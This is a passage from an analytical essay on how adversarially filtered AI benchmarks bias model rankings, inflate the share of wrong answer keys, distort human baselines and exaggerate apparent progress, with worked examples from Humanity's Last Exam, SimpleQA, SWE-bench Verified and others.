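The order hardly changes from column to column. The paper claims that the ranking of the left-out models matches the full ranking everywhere, and it does, except that Nemotron and Gemma-3 swap places. Only 0.2 points separate those two, and each left-out model faced a slightly different set of items anyway.

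The cost column gives less reason to trust comparisons between pool models and newcomers. Llama-3.3-70B lost six points on 191 items that are in the published test only because it, and no other pool model, got them wrong. No items were included because a newcomer got them wrong, so a new model that scores three points more than Llama-3.3-70B on the published set may well be the weaker of the two.

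The builders ran one outside check, on Qwen3.8-27B, which took no part in the selection. It scored 72.0% on the full set, 1.9 points behind gemma-4-31B, but the two tied at 59.0% on the published set. Gemma-4's lead disappeared, although the paper describes the ranking as surviving exactly. Gemma-4 answered all 969 removed items correctly, while Qwen's two scores imply that it got about 50 of them wrong, so removing them favoured Qwen. This bias is worth about three points, which is small next to most gaps on the leaderboard but large enough to reorder models with close scores.

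Both tables of scores also omit Llama-3.1-405B, one of the seven pool models, though it appears in a note on how the builders ran the tests. Judging by the pool averages, it scored about 78% on the full set and 66% on the published one, which would put it second. That fits the rest of the data, so the omission probably hides nothing about the pool's order. But outside readers can't see how this model fared when the builders left it out of the pool. The pool also contains two Llama and two Gemma models, so when the builders left out one of these, another from the same family remained.

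For models outside the pool, it is more informative to compare the benchmark's ranking with the ranking on a much larger test that the builders published, which draws on Taiwan's national examinations and was not filtered against any model. Over the 107 models with scores on both tests, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.97, where 1 would mean an identical order. The builders point out that a very wide range of scores inflates this figure. Among the top twenty models, it is 0.89. The two tests cover different knowledge, so even without filtering, the rankings would not have matched perfectly.

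The percentages went out of date much faster than the ranking. The builders froze the pool on 24 August 2026, when its scores ran from 46.9% to 74.6%, a band meant to lie around a passing mark. By mid-October the leaderboard had 108 models, of which 29 were inside the band and 22 above it, and the best scored 91.6%. According to the paper, the band described the field for about six weeks, but a test may separate models for a long time, even after its stated range of scores is no longer true.

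Prompt wording was a larger threat to the ranking than selection. On the examination test, Mistral-Large came last at 58.2% because it copied a misleading example character in the prompt and answered with Chinese ordinals instead of the letters A to D. After the builders reworded the prompt, it scored 83.9% and came first in the pool.

### The same rule on older tests

Removing only the items that every model gets right has also worked on better-known benchmarks. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) applied this rule to three multiple-choice tests: ARC (school science), MMLU (57 academic subjects) and CommonsenseQA. They called an item easy if seven leading open models, mostly from different organisations, all answered it correctly with a confidence above 0.8. They removed the easy items except a random 10%, kept in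 case future models lose the ability to answer them.

They also removed half of each cluster of near-duplicates and the items that all seven models answered correctly from the options alone, since the models had probably seen those items in training. Altogether this cut ARC by 69%, MMLU by 43% and CommonsenseQA by 34%. Scores fell by several points or more. Qwen2-72B, for example, went from 93.9% to 83.0% on ARC.

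They then compared the order of 29 models before and after, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Tau was 0.951 for ARC, 0.978 for MMLU and 0.965 for CommonsenseQA. Of the 406 pairs, about ten changed order on ARC and four or five on MMLU.

Part of this agreement is automatic, as it was for the Taiwan pool. At least six of the seven filter models are among the 29, and removing items that all the filter models get right cannot change their order relative to one another. The results for the other models are real evidence.

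Gupta and colleagues also checked the rankings against Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. After filtering, the correlation between accuracy and Arena ratings rose from 0.783 to 0.845 on ARC and from 0.764 to 0.776 on MMLU, and fell from 0.666 to 0.660 on CommonsenseQA. With 29 models, the smaller changes mean little, but there is no sign that filtering made the rankings worse.

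### Why the experiments disagree

The results appear to conflict because the filters work very differently. The Taiwan filter removed an item only if all seven models answered it correctly, so every pool model lost the same number of correct answers. AFLite relies on a single adversary, so that model and its relatives lose the most.

The rules also have opposite effects on the gaps between models. On the Taiwan test, the gap between the best and worst pool models grew by more than half. On MNLI, the strongest adversaries reduced the range of the 18 models' scores from about 31 points to about ten. A small bias therefore does little harm on the Taiwan test but can determine the ranking on MNLI.

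I think these two differences explain most of the disagreement, though the experiments also differ in how thoroughly they tested the rankings. Phang and colleagues tried 18 adversaries and compared the rankings that each produced. The Taiwan builders used one pool with minor variations and did not filter their items with a single strong model, so nobody knows whether the ranking would have held if they had. The subject may also matter, since a question about a Taiwanese restaurant usually has a clearer answer than a question about what a sentence implies.

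A builder who wants a safe ranking should therefore use a varied pool of models and remove only the items that every model in it gets right. Phang and colleagues suggested a varied group of adversaries as a possible remedy for the bias against any single adversary. But a gentle filter may not make the test hard enough. The more aggressively a builder filters, the closer the pool models' scores get to zero. At the extreme, the builder keeps only the items that every pool model fails, so they all score zero and the test can't rank them, even if one was far better than the rest.

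### SimpleQA and the direction of the bias

A reader can sometimes trust a ranking knowing only the direction of the bias, not its size. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, is an example. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how paid writers saw answers from four OpenAI models to each question they wrote, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was incorrect. For most of the data collection, all four models were versions of GPT-4. Near the end, the researchers replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and get some signal on smaller models.

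Wei and colleagues knew that this might produce a test that was hard only for OpenAI's models. As a "sanity check", they also tested Anthropic's Claude models. Claude's scores were not especially high either, so they concluded that the test is probably hard for leading models in general.

That check is reasonable for its intended purpose. It shows that the questions are not easy for other developers' models, but not that the comparison between developers is fair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%. Claude's score would be the same even if the selection had lowered GPT-4o's score by ten points and not affected Claude's.

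The selection probably lowered the scores of OpenAI's models more than Claude's, and GPT-4o still scored higher. Correcting for the bias would most likely widen its lead, so the ranking of these two models by plain percentage of correct answers is fairly reliable for this kind of question.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes GPT-4o if the score counts only the questions each model tried to answer. Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44.5% right and GPT-4o 38.0%. The selection rule favours Claude here, because each question had to draw a wrong answer from an OpenAI model, and a refusal did not count. Claude, which was not used in the selection, may be more reliable when it answers, but SimpleQA is weak evidence for that.

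A later version of the test raises the same issue. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) cut the test to 1,000 questions by removing wrong labels and duplicates and balancing the topics. They reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led with an F1 score of 55.6, ahead of models including OpenAI's GPT-5. F1 combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The original questions had been selected against OpenAI models, so any remaining bias favours Gemini. However, GPT-5 is much newer than those models and may share few of their mistakes. To settle whether any bias remains, a reader would need the candidate questions that the question writers gave up on, which are not part of the test.

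### Different without being better

Bowman and Dahl object to these rankings for a different reason. Even if nobody has misread a score yet, the test encourages the wrong kind of work. A new model can top the leaderboard by making fewer errors than the adversary, or merely by making different ones. The new errors don't lower its score because the test lacks the items that would expose them. They worry that researchers will therefore build models that are "different without being better".

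The formula shows how much a model can gain by making different errors from the adversary. Suppose the adversary always fails the same 300 of 1,000 items, and these form the filtered set. One team improves the adversary so that it gets 100 of them right and makes no new mistakes. Its accuracy on the full pool rises from 70% to 80%, but it scores 33% on the filtered set. Another team builds a model that is 70% accurate on the pool, with errors unrelated to the adversary's. That model scores 70% on the filtered set, so it ranks well above the improved adversary despite being less accurate on the pool.

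Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer might do this deliberately by training a model only on text the adversary had not seen, so that the two would share fewer mistakes. They don't claim that anyone has done so. It can also happen unintentionally, and XLNet's lead over RoBERTa on the later rounds of Adversarial NLI may be an example.

They also object that filtering can reduce coverage by removing every item that tests a skill the adversary has mastered, even if the skill is essential to the task. If the adversary handles negation perfectly, the filtered set contains no items that depend on negation, so a new model could be very bad at negation without its score dropping.

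Bowman goes further in his slides, saying that test sets built entirely from one system's failures cannot measure relative performance at all. He calls the distortions "ranking artifacts", meaning predictable patterns in a ranking that have nothing to do with ability. He is right about the adversary and closely related models, but the general claim seems too strong to me, since the stronger models still did relatively better on the human-written sets that Phang and colleagues tested. The Taiwan test and the SMART-filtered sets are not really counterexamples, because they are built from the failures of any of seven models rather than just one.

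*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) gives the main defence of adversarial writing. It argues that average performance is much less interesting than worst-case performance, because the worst case is what matters when people rely on a system for something critical. A standard test made up mostly of easy items can hide serious failures that people trying to break a model will find.

I find this persuasive as a reason to search for failures, but it does little to defend the rankings. A test built against model A contains A's worst cases but leaves out most of model B's, which are different. If B scores well on the test, it has avoided A's problems, but its own may be just as bad. Comparing the two models in the worst case requires searching for failures in both.

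Kiela and colleagues designed their platform to keep adding rounds against the best current models, which limits the bias toward models that differ from the original target. If a model reaches the top only by making different mistakes, it can become the next target, and the people writing the test examples will look for those mistakes, so its advantage lasts only until the next round. This works if new rounds are added and people report results on the latest one. In practice, researchers often use a fixed set for years, and its original bias remains.

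For the fourth round of its inference task, Dynabench used two adversaries with different architectures, partly so that the data would not reflect the weaknesses of only one. This should reduce the bias against either adversary, but models that resemble neither still have an advantage.

*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) takes a position between the two camps. It accepts that harder examples are useful for evaluation and retraining, but warns that they depend directly on the behaviour of the model they were written against. Writers may concentrate on a few of that model's weaknesses, and adding many such examples can give rare events too much weight.

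The two sides agree more about comparisons that score how hard it is to make each model fail. Bowman and Dahl suggest occasional competitions in which people try to collect valid items that each of several systems gets wrong, and the organisers compare how difficult that was for each system. Bowman's slides also describe adversarial collection as promising for comparing the robustness of a known set of models. Kiela and colleagues propose measuring a model's error rate in live interaction with people, arguing that a stronger model will have fewer weaknesses to find.

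Having people attack each model separately avoids the problem in the formula, because no model is scored on another's failures. It also counts the attacks that fail. But it takes far more work than running a finished test, since each new model needs a new round of attacks. The attackers also have to be equally skilled and motivated each time, or the comparison will partly measure differences between the attackers.

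## Wrong answer keys, disputed items and human baselines

Every comparison so far has assumed that the answer key is right. On an ordinary test, a few wrong keys do little harm, because they lower each able model's score by only a point or two. Selecting the items a model fails raises the proportion of wrong keys. If the model answers correctly but the key is wrong, the filter marks the answer as a failure, and the builder keeps the item just as if it had been too hard for the model.

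### How failures collect wrong keys

Suppose 30 items in a pool of 1,000 have a wrong key, and the adversary is marked wrong on all 30. If it gets 90% of the other 970 right, it has 97 real failures and 30 false ones, so 24% of the 127 items the builder keeps are miskeyed. A better adversary, which gets 98% of the 970 right, has only about 19 real failures but the same 30 false ones, so 61% of the roughly 49 items kept are miskeyed.

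These errors lower the ceiling, the highest score a perfectly able test-taker could get. The ceiling is 97% on the whole pool. The table gives the ceiling after filtering with adversaries of different strengths.

| Adversary's accuracy on correctly keyed items | Items kept | Share miskeyed | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 321 | 9% | 91% |
| 90% | 127 | 24% | 76% |
| 98% | 49 | 61% | 39% |
| 99.5% | 35 | 86% | 14% |

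In general, if a share *e* of the pool has a wrong key and the adversary gets a share *a* of the other items right, the ceiling is:

(1 − *e*)(1 − *a*) / [*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)]

As *a* approaches 1, the ceiling approaches zero. A builder who picks the strongest available adversary to get the hardest test also gets the test with the largest share of errors. A model that answers about nine in ten of the sound items correctly scores only 35% on the 49-item set.

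The example assumes that the adversary never matches a wrong key. In practice it might do so by luck, by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the key, or because the key leaked into its training data. Even if the stronger adversary matched a quarter of the wrong keys, 54% of the items it failed would still be miskeyed.

Human checking helps, but it has to be very accurate. If reviewers removed two-thirds of the miskeyed items from the 49-item set and kept every sound item, about a third of the remaining items would still be miskeyed.

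The same effect makes a model's failures a good place to look for errors in the answer key. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, used 73 multiple-choice questions from three exams. The researchers reviewed by hand every question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam with 25 such questions. One of them listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with scores near zero were hard, depended on images, or referred to other questions that the models could not see. This kind of search takes little work, but it misses any wrong key that two or more models match.

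### What the audits found

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from real projects. The answer key is a set of hidden tests that check whether a model's fix works. Nobody built the benchmark against a model, but an audit of the problems that one model often failed shows what a filter against that model would have kept.

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws in the tests or the description that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

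In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct fixes because of implementation details. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behavior the description did not specify. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one.

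These errors remained after an earlier clean-up. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove faults of this kind by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems and keeping 500.

The audit found flaws in about 82 problems, or 16% of SWE-bench Verified. It left 362 problems unchecked, so the 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems it covered. If the unchecked problems are all sound, about 84% of the benchmark is free of serious flaws. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so there was probably little left to gain by legitimate means.

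A model can still pass a flawed test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the project had added this parameter in a later version. OpenAI treats this as a sign that the model had seen related material in training. When flawed tests limit the score a model should be able to reach, a score above that limit suggests memorisation more than skill.

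Humanity's Last Exam is a more direct case, since its builders kept only questions that leading models had failed. In 2025 FutureHouse, a developer of AI research tools, audited its 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching agent and outside experts. According to the summary in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, and the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

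The organisers then ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and reported that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. Much of the gap between the two audits may therefore come from different ways of counting disagreement.

The broadest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. It kept 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and could not settle 689. Some of the revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which has no effect on a model's score, so the 73% of questions that were revised or unsettled cannot all be counted as wrong.

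The table shows accuracy before and after the corrections, first on all text-only questions and then on those where Zhai and colleagues changed the question or answer.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
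| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

If a model's overall gain came only from the changed questions, dividing it by the model's gain on those questions gives their share of the exam. For most of the models this is about 26%, so the auditors found a fault they thought worth fixing in the question or answer of roughly a quarter of the text-only items. This estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure, but it also counts unclear wording and formatting errors as well as wrong keys.

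The corrected questions were no harder for these models than the rest of the exam. Many had probably passed the original filter because they were faulty.

The corrections raised overall scores by 8 to 12 points and broke one tie, but otherwise left the models in the same order. The gaps between models changed, with Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrinking from 7.1 points to 4.9.

The corrected scores may be somewhat too high. Zhai and colleagues had several leading models answer each question repeatedly and used the results as evidence about the answer key, though experts made the final decision. If reviewers were more willing to change a key when the models agreed on another answer, the new keys will be biased towards the answers models tend to give. Reviewers in this kind of audit are also less likely to notice a wrong key when it matches the models' answers.

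### Mistakes and real disagreements

Some of the answers flagged as wrong in these audits are mistakes, while others are ones on which competent people disagree. One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that only five atoms of it have ever existed, that it is probably a solid, and that some chemists doubt whether it counts as noble.

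Another question was about speculative decoding, in which one language model drafts text and a second accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to say how often the second model should accept the draft if the two models are identical. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because the hardware computes the two steps in slightly different ways. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the mathematics. They are right about the algorithm, but the original answer may well describe real machines, so the dispute is partly about what the question meant.

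The builder can correct a mistaken key, but if experts still disagree after checking the facts, there may be no correct key. Even a perfectly able test-taker will then match the official answer only some of the time. Suppose a filtered set of 100 items has 24 wrong keys and 20 disputed items on which able people agree with the key 60% of the time. The ceiling is 68%, from the 56 remaining items plus 12 of the disputed ones.

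Filtering raises the share of disputed items as well as the share of wrong answer keys. Phang and colleagues filtered four tests with 18 different adversaries. They could measure disagreement on two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, because five people had labelled each test item. The builders of those tests had accepted an item if at least three of the five agreed, and used the majority label as the key. Agreement was high on the items removed in the first round, whichever adversary did the filtering. Among the items that survived, agreement fell almost steadily as the adversary got stronger.

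Labels alone cannot explain why people disagree on the surviving items. Phang and colleagues say these items might be mislabelled, truly ambiguous, or hard enough for careless people to get wrong. They add that combining several adversaries would not help, since every adversary they tried left too many low-agreement items.

They suggest keeping disputed items but scoring them differently. A builder could collect more labels for each one and ask the model to predict how people's answers divide. If 60 of 100 people chose one label and 40 chose another, a model would score well by predicting that split, and the score would no longer depend on which label had the majority. This suits judgements about what a sentence implies, but it makes less sense for a chemistry question, where the majority may be wrong.

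### Human scores on selected items

Builders often publish a human score beside the models' scores so that readers can compare a low model score with it. Selection distorts the human score too. Disputed items lower it, because when the original annotators split three to two on an item, a new annotator will probably match the key only about 60% of the time.

Selecting items that people got right raises the human baseline. Suppose an expert scores 70% on a pool of 1,000 items, with the same pattern of results as model A in the earlier example. A builder who tests the expert once and keeps only the items answered correctly has 700 items and a recorded human score of 100%. About 100 of those correct answers were lucky, and the expert would repeat only half of them on a second attempt, getting about 650 of the 700 items right, or 93%.

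GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that developers often use to compare models with experts, has this problem. Its builders kept questions partly because experts had answered them correctly, so those experts' score is not a fair baseline. The score of experts who answered the questions later, and had no influence on which ones stayed, is a better baseline. Even that score reflects how experts do on questions that experts tend to get right more than how they do across their field, just as 93% is higher than the 70% in the example.

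The distortion is worst when the builder selects items that humans get right and the model gets wrong. Suppose a model has the same 70% accuracy and the same pattern of consistency as the expert, but its errors are unrelated to the expert's. If the builder keeps only the items that the expert got right and the model got wrong, the expert scores 93% on a fresh attempt at those items and the model 17%, although both score 70% on the full pool.

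A human baseline can also mislead because it combines many people's results. In ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, every task was solved by at least two people, so the group's combined score is 100%, but the average test-taker scored 60%. A task can meet the two-person standard even if most people fail it. If ten people each have a 25% chance of solving a task, at least two of them will succeed about 76% of the time. A model that scored 70% would beat the average test-taker but fall short of the group.

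Model scores on Humanity's Last Exam are harder to compare with human performance. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and colleagues (2026) write in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that low scores on the exam show a marked gap between models and human experts, but their main results give scores only for models. An expert wrote each question, so presumably at least one person can answer it if the answer key is right. But the exam covers more than a hundred subjects, and any one expert would probably get most of the questions wrong.

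### Defining difficulty by human ability

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) propose a measure called AdvScore in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, under which an item is adversarial only if it is easier for skilled people than for skilled models. The calculation uses item response theory.

1. Collect answers to every item from people and models, and fit a curve to each item. The chance that a test-taker with ability *s* gets an item right is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*s* − *b*))), where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is how sharply it separates weaker from stronger test-takers.
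2. Average the abilities of the people who are above the human average, and do the same for the models. Use the curve to predict how likely each of these two averages is to get the item right. The difference is the margin, *m*.
3. Among the most skilled people, measure how much the predicted chances vary. This is *d*, which is meant to detect ambiguous items.
4. Compute a bonus, *k*, between 0 and 1, which rises with *a*.

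The item's AdvScore is then:

[*m* / (1 + *d*)] × (1 + *k*)

A dataset's AdvScore is the average of its items' scores. Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four question sets, using ten models released up to 2024. Two of the sets, Bamboogle and FM2, had negative scores from 2022 onwards, so the models had become better at them than the people were. A third, TrickMe, had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. The researchers' own set, AdvQA, had the highest score in 2024, at 0.31. They had recruited expert trivia writers for it and rewarded those whose questions got the highest AdvScores.

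AdvScore can show that a test has stopped exploiting weaknesses specific to models. It also gives little credit to most items with a wrong key. If able people and models both give the right answer to such an item, both are scored as wrong, so the margin between them is close to zero. The measure fails if people make the same mistake as the key, because an item that the models answered correctly then looks like one that only people can solve.

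The penalty for ambiguity seems to have little effect. The average *d* in the four sets ranged from 0.01 to 0.11, which lowers a score by about a tenth at most. The penalty may also fail to lower the scores of the items it is meant to penalize. On an ambiguous item, ability makes hardly any difference, so *a* is near zero and the formula gives every expert about a 50% chance of answering correctly. Because these predicted chances barely vary, *d* is also near zero. The item's score stays low because the margin is near zero too. The penalty is largest for items that sharply separate experts by ability and whose difficulty lies in the middle of the experts' range, and these items may be well written.

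The result also depends on who takes part, because "skilled" means only above the average of the people recruited. The human answers for Bamboogle came from 165 paid online workers. When asked who directed the highest-grossing film, one worker replied "No idea", while GPT-4 named James Cameron. If the workers had been keen filmgoers, the margin on that question might have been positive.

Sung and colleagues acknowledge that AdvScore is hard to use because it needs answers from experts. Collecting them is manageable for trivia, but for many questions in Humanity's Last Exam only a handful of specialists could provide them.

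Even with good human answers, AdvScore measures a gap between people and models, so a score of 0.31 does not measure the share of trivia questions a model can answer. If a builder used AdvScore to choose items and kept only the highest-scoring ones, the set would again favour questions that people got right and models got wrong, and it could show a large gap even if people and models were equally able.

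## What a rise in scores over time shows

The gap between people and models on a filtered set usually shrinks as newer models come out. On the full set of Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 8% in early 2025 to 46% in May 2026. Part of such a rise can happen without any model becoming more capable, and the benchmark builder's choices affect how steep the rest looks.

### Why a filtered set exaggerates progress

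In the thousand-item example, model A's score on the items it failed rises from 0% to 17% when the builder runs it again, because some of those failures were due to chance. An equally able model with unrelated errors scores 70% on the same items. If the second model came out a year later, a chart of these scores would show a steep rise, although neither model is better.

Real improvements look bigger too. The improved adversary, for example, gained 10 points on the pool but 33 on the filtered set. If a successor makes no new mistakes, its gain on the filtered set is its gain on the pool divided by the share of the pool that the adversary failed. If the adversary always fails the same 5% of the pool, such a successor would need to gain only 2.5 points on the pool to lift the filtered score from 0% to 50%.

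Adversarial writing may make the climb even steeper. Writers usually stop once the model fails, so many of their items may be only slightly too hard for it, and a small improvement could be enough to answer many of them. Esposito and Zhang (2026) use a simple model of how tests lose their value in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, in which an item separates models best when its difficulty is close to their ability. If most items have about the same difficulty, scores will barely move while models are well below that level, then climb quickly as models pass it.

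### How the organisers filtered Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, a data company, collected the questions for *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from nearly 1,000 experts, with $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. Before an expert could submit a question, the organisers' system tried it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. If the question had no image, the system also tried it on o1-mini and o1-preview. An expert could submit a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model could be right, to allow for a lucky guess.

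The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which include revised versions of the same question. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers, and 2,500 are in the public exam. The organisers also keep a private set to check whether developers have trained their models on the public questions.

When Phan and colleagues ran the finished exam, the adversary models no longer scored zero. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. They say the low scores are "partially by design" and attribute the correct answers to noise, since a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. They could have removed these questions too, but chose not to. They warn that "small inflections close to zero accuracy are not strongly indicative of progress".

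Differences between the models' errors seem to have affected scores less than they could have. Grok 2, which was not an adversary model, scored 3.2% on the text-only questions, where the four main adversaries scored between 2.3% and 7.8%. Fewer than one attempt in five produced a question that went to reviewers, presumably because the models could answer most of the rest. If Grok 2's errors had been unrelated to the adversaries' errors, it would probably have scored far above 3%. The questions that got through were therefore hard for models of that generation in general.

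These results suggest that selection explains the first several points of the rise. It could explain more for a model from 2026, which may differ from the adversaries more than Grok 2 did, but it seems unlikely to explain a rise to 46%.

### The scores since early 2025

Published scores for the exam are based on different sets of questions and different test conditions. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, a page from a company that has its own system to promote, says that people often mix scores on the full set with scores on the text-only questions, and that the official leaderboard leaves out models using tools such as web search. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, the text-only questions make up 86% of the exam.

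The exam has also changed. In February 2025 Fortune (2025) described it as having more than 3,000 questions, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)* gives 2,700 for a later version. The organisers settled on 2,500 in April 2025, after removing errors and questions that were easy to look up. They identified the easily looked-up questions by finding ones that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, then checking each by hand. The questions were therefore selected against models a second time, in this case models with search tools.

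In September 2026 the organisers released HLE-Diamond, a subset of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, says that half the questions test reasoning and half test knowledge, and that models answer without tools. The company now lists the original exam as a legacy test.

The table gives the best score in each of six sets of results. The May 2026 figure comes from a Scale AI table reproduced in Wikiwand's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a copy of an encyclopedia article. The last figure comes from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

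| Date | Questions and conditions | Best score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Full set, no tools | 8.0% (o1) | Phan and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | Text-only, no tools | 13.4% (o3-mini, high effort) | Phan and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Earlier, larger set, with research tools | 26.6% (OpenAI's deep research) | Fortune |
| 1 April 2025 | Text-only, before the final revision | 18.6% | Scale AI |
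| 1 May 2026 | Full set, no tools | 46.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | Wikiwand |
| Late October 2026 | HLE-Diamond, no tools | 68% (Claude Opus 5.5) | IT之家 |

Only the first and fifth rows should be plotted on the same line of a chart. They show a rise of about 38 points in a little over a year. Scale AI's table omits some results, though. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* gives a best score of 48.4%, for Gemini 3 Deep Think, in February 2026.

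The 68% does not show that the best score on the full exam has passed two-thirds, because it comes from a curated subset, and curation alone can raise scores. *The Missing Primitive* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, used a subset of the exam from which experts had removed faulty questions, and warns that its scores are much higher than those usually reported for the full exam. Curation probably also explains some of the gap between 46% and 68%. Scores within HLE-Diamond are easier to compare because the questions are the same. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%.

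Some of the 38-point rise on the full set may also have come from models training on the questions, which have been public since January 2025. Esposito and Zhang point out that such leaks can make scores rise faster than the skill behind them. Scores on the private set would help show how much this has happened.

### Why ratios have no meaning

On Scale AI's text-only leaderboard of 1 April 2025, the top model scored 18.57% and a model near the bottom scored 2.62%. The top model is not seven times better at answering expert questions, even though its score is about seven times as high.

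Suppose an old model gets 40 of 1,000 items right and a new one gets 280, including all 40 of the old model's. The new score is seven times the old one. If the builder had filtered a little more strictly and removed 30 of the items both models get right, the old model would have 10 right out of 970 and the new one 250, which is 25 times as many. If the builder had instead left in 1,000 easy items that both models get right, the scores would be 52% and 64%, and the new score would be only about 1.2 times the old one.

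The models are the same in all three cases, and the new one always gets 240 more items right. The ratio changes because the builder decided how many items the old model would get right. The difference in percentage points has no fixed meaning either, since it falls from 24 to 12 when the builder adds the easy items.

Ratios between low scores are also very noisy. Scale AI gives margins of error of 1.57 points for the top score and 0.64 for the low one. Within those margins, the ratio could be anywhere from about five to about ten.

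Fortune's report on deep research made both mistakes. It called the agent's 26.6% a "nearly threefold jump" over the roughly 9% of earlier models, and suggested that AI might be more than a quarter of the way to surpassing the boundaries of human knowledge. The first claim depends on a baseline set by the filter, and it compares an agent that could do up to half an hour of research with models that had no such help. The second treats the exam as a fair sample of human knowledge, which its organisers never tried to collect.

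A later model's higher score on the same questions, under the same conditions, is evidence of progress. The evidence is more reliable if neither model was an adversary, since the filter lowered the adversaries' scores. Each model's answers to individual questions are more informative still, because a reader can count the questions that only the newer model gets right and those that only the older one does. If the second count is large, the newer model has lost some abilities while gaining others.

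Stanford AIMS Lab publishes a record of this kind, covering 19 models and 1,792 of the exam's questions. But it has results for only 39% of the possible model-question pairs. If the gaps were random, two models would have about 270 questions in common, which is enough to detect a large improvement but not a small one.

### Hard tests with other selection rules

We can also judge how much selection matters by looking at hard tests whose builders did not select items that a model had failed. On such a test, there is no adversary that failed some items by chance and might pass them on another try, and a new model gains nothing by making different errors from an adversary. A fast rise in scores must therefore have some other cause.

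FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI, meets this condition only partly. In June 2025 Scientific American reported on a meeting where mathematicians wrote problems for it and earned $7,500 for each one that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve. At least some of the problems were therefore written adversarially.

Its scores rose even faster than those on Humanity's Last Exam. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) puts the best score on the original 50 problems at about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

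The corrections cannot explain most of the rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) reports that the update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if the same share of Tier 4 was faulty, and the best model of July 2025 had solved all of those problems without getting credit, its true score would have been only about 47%, which leaves a rise of about 50 points.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to meeting the condition. It consists of game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. That standard depends on what people can do and does not require any particular model to fail. But ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, looks for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. A designer who knows what current models do badly can favour those tasks without running a model on each one, so the test is not a neutral sample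 either.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3*, the best model scored 0.50% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September. That is a rise of 62 points in under six months, compared with 38 points in more than a year on the full set of Humanity's Last Exam.

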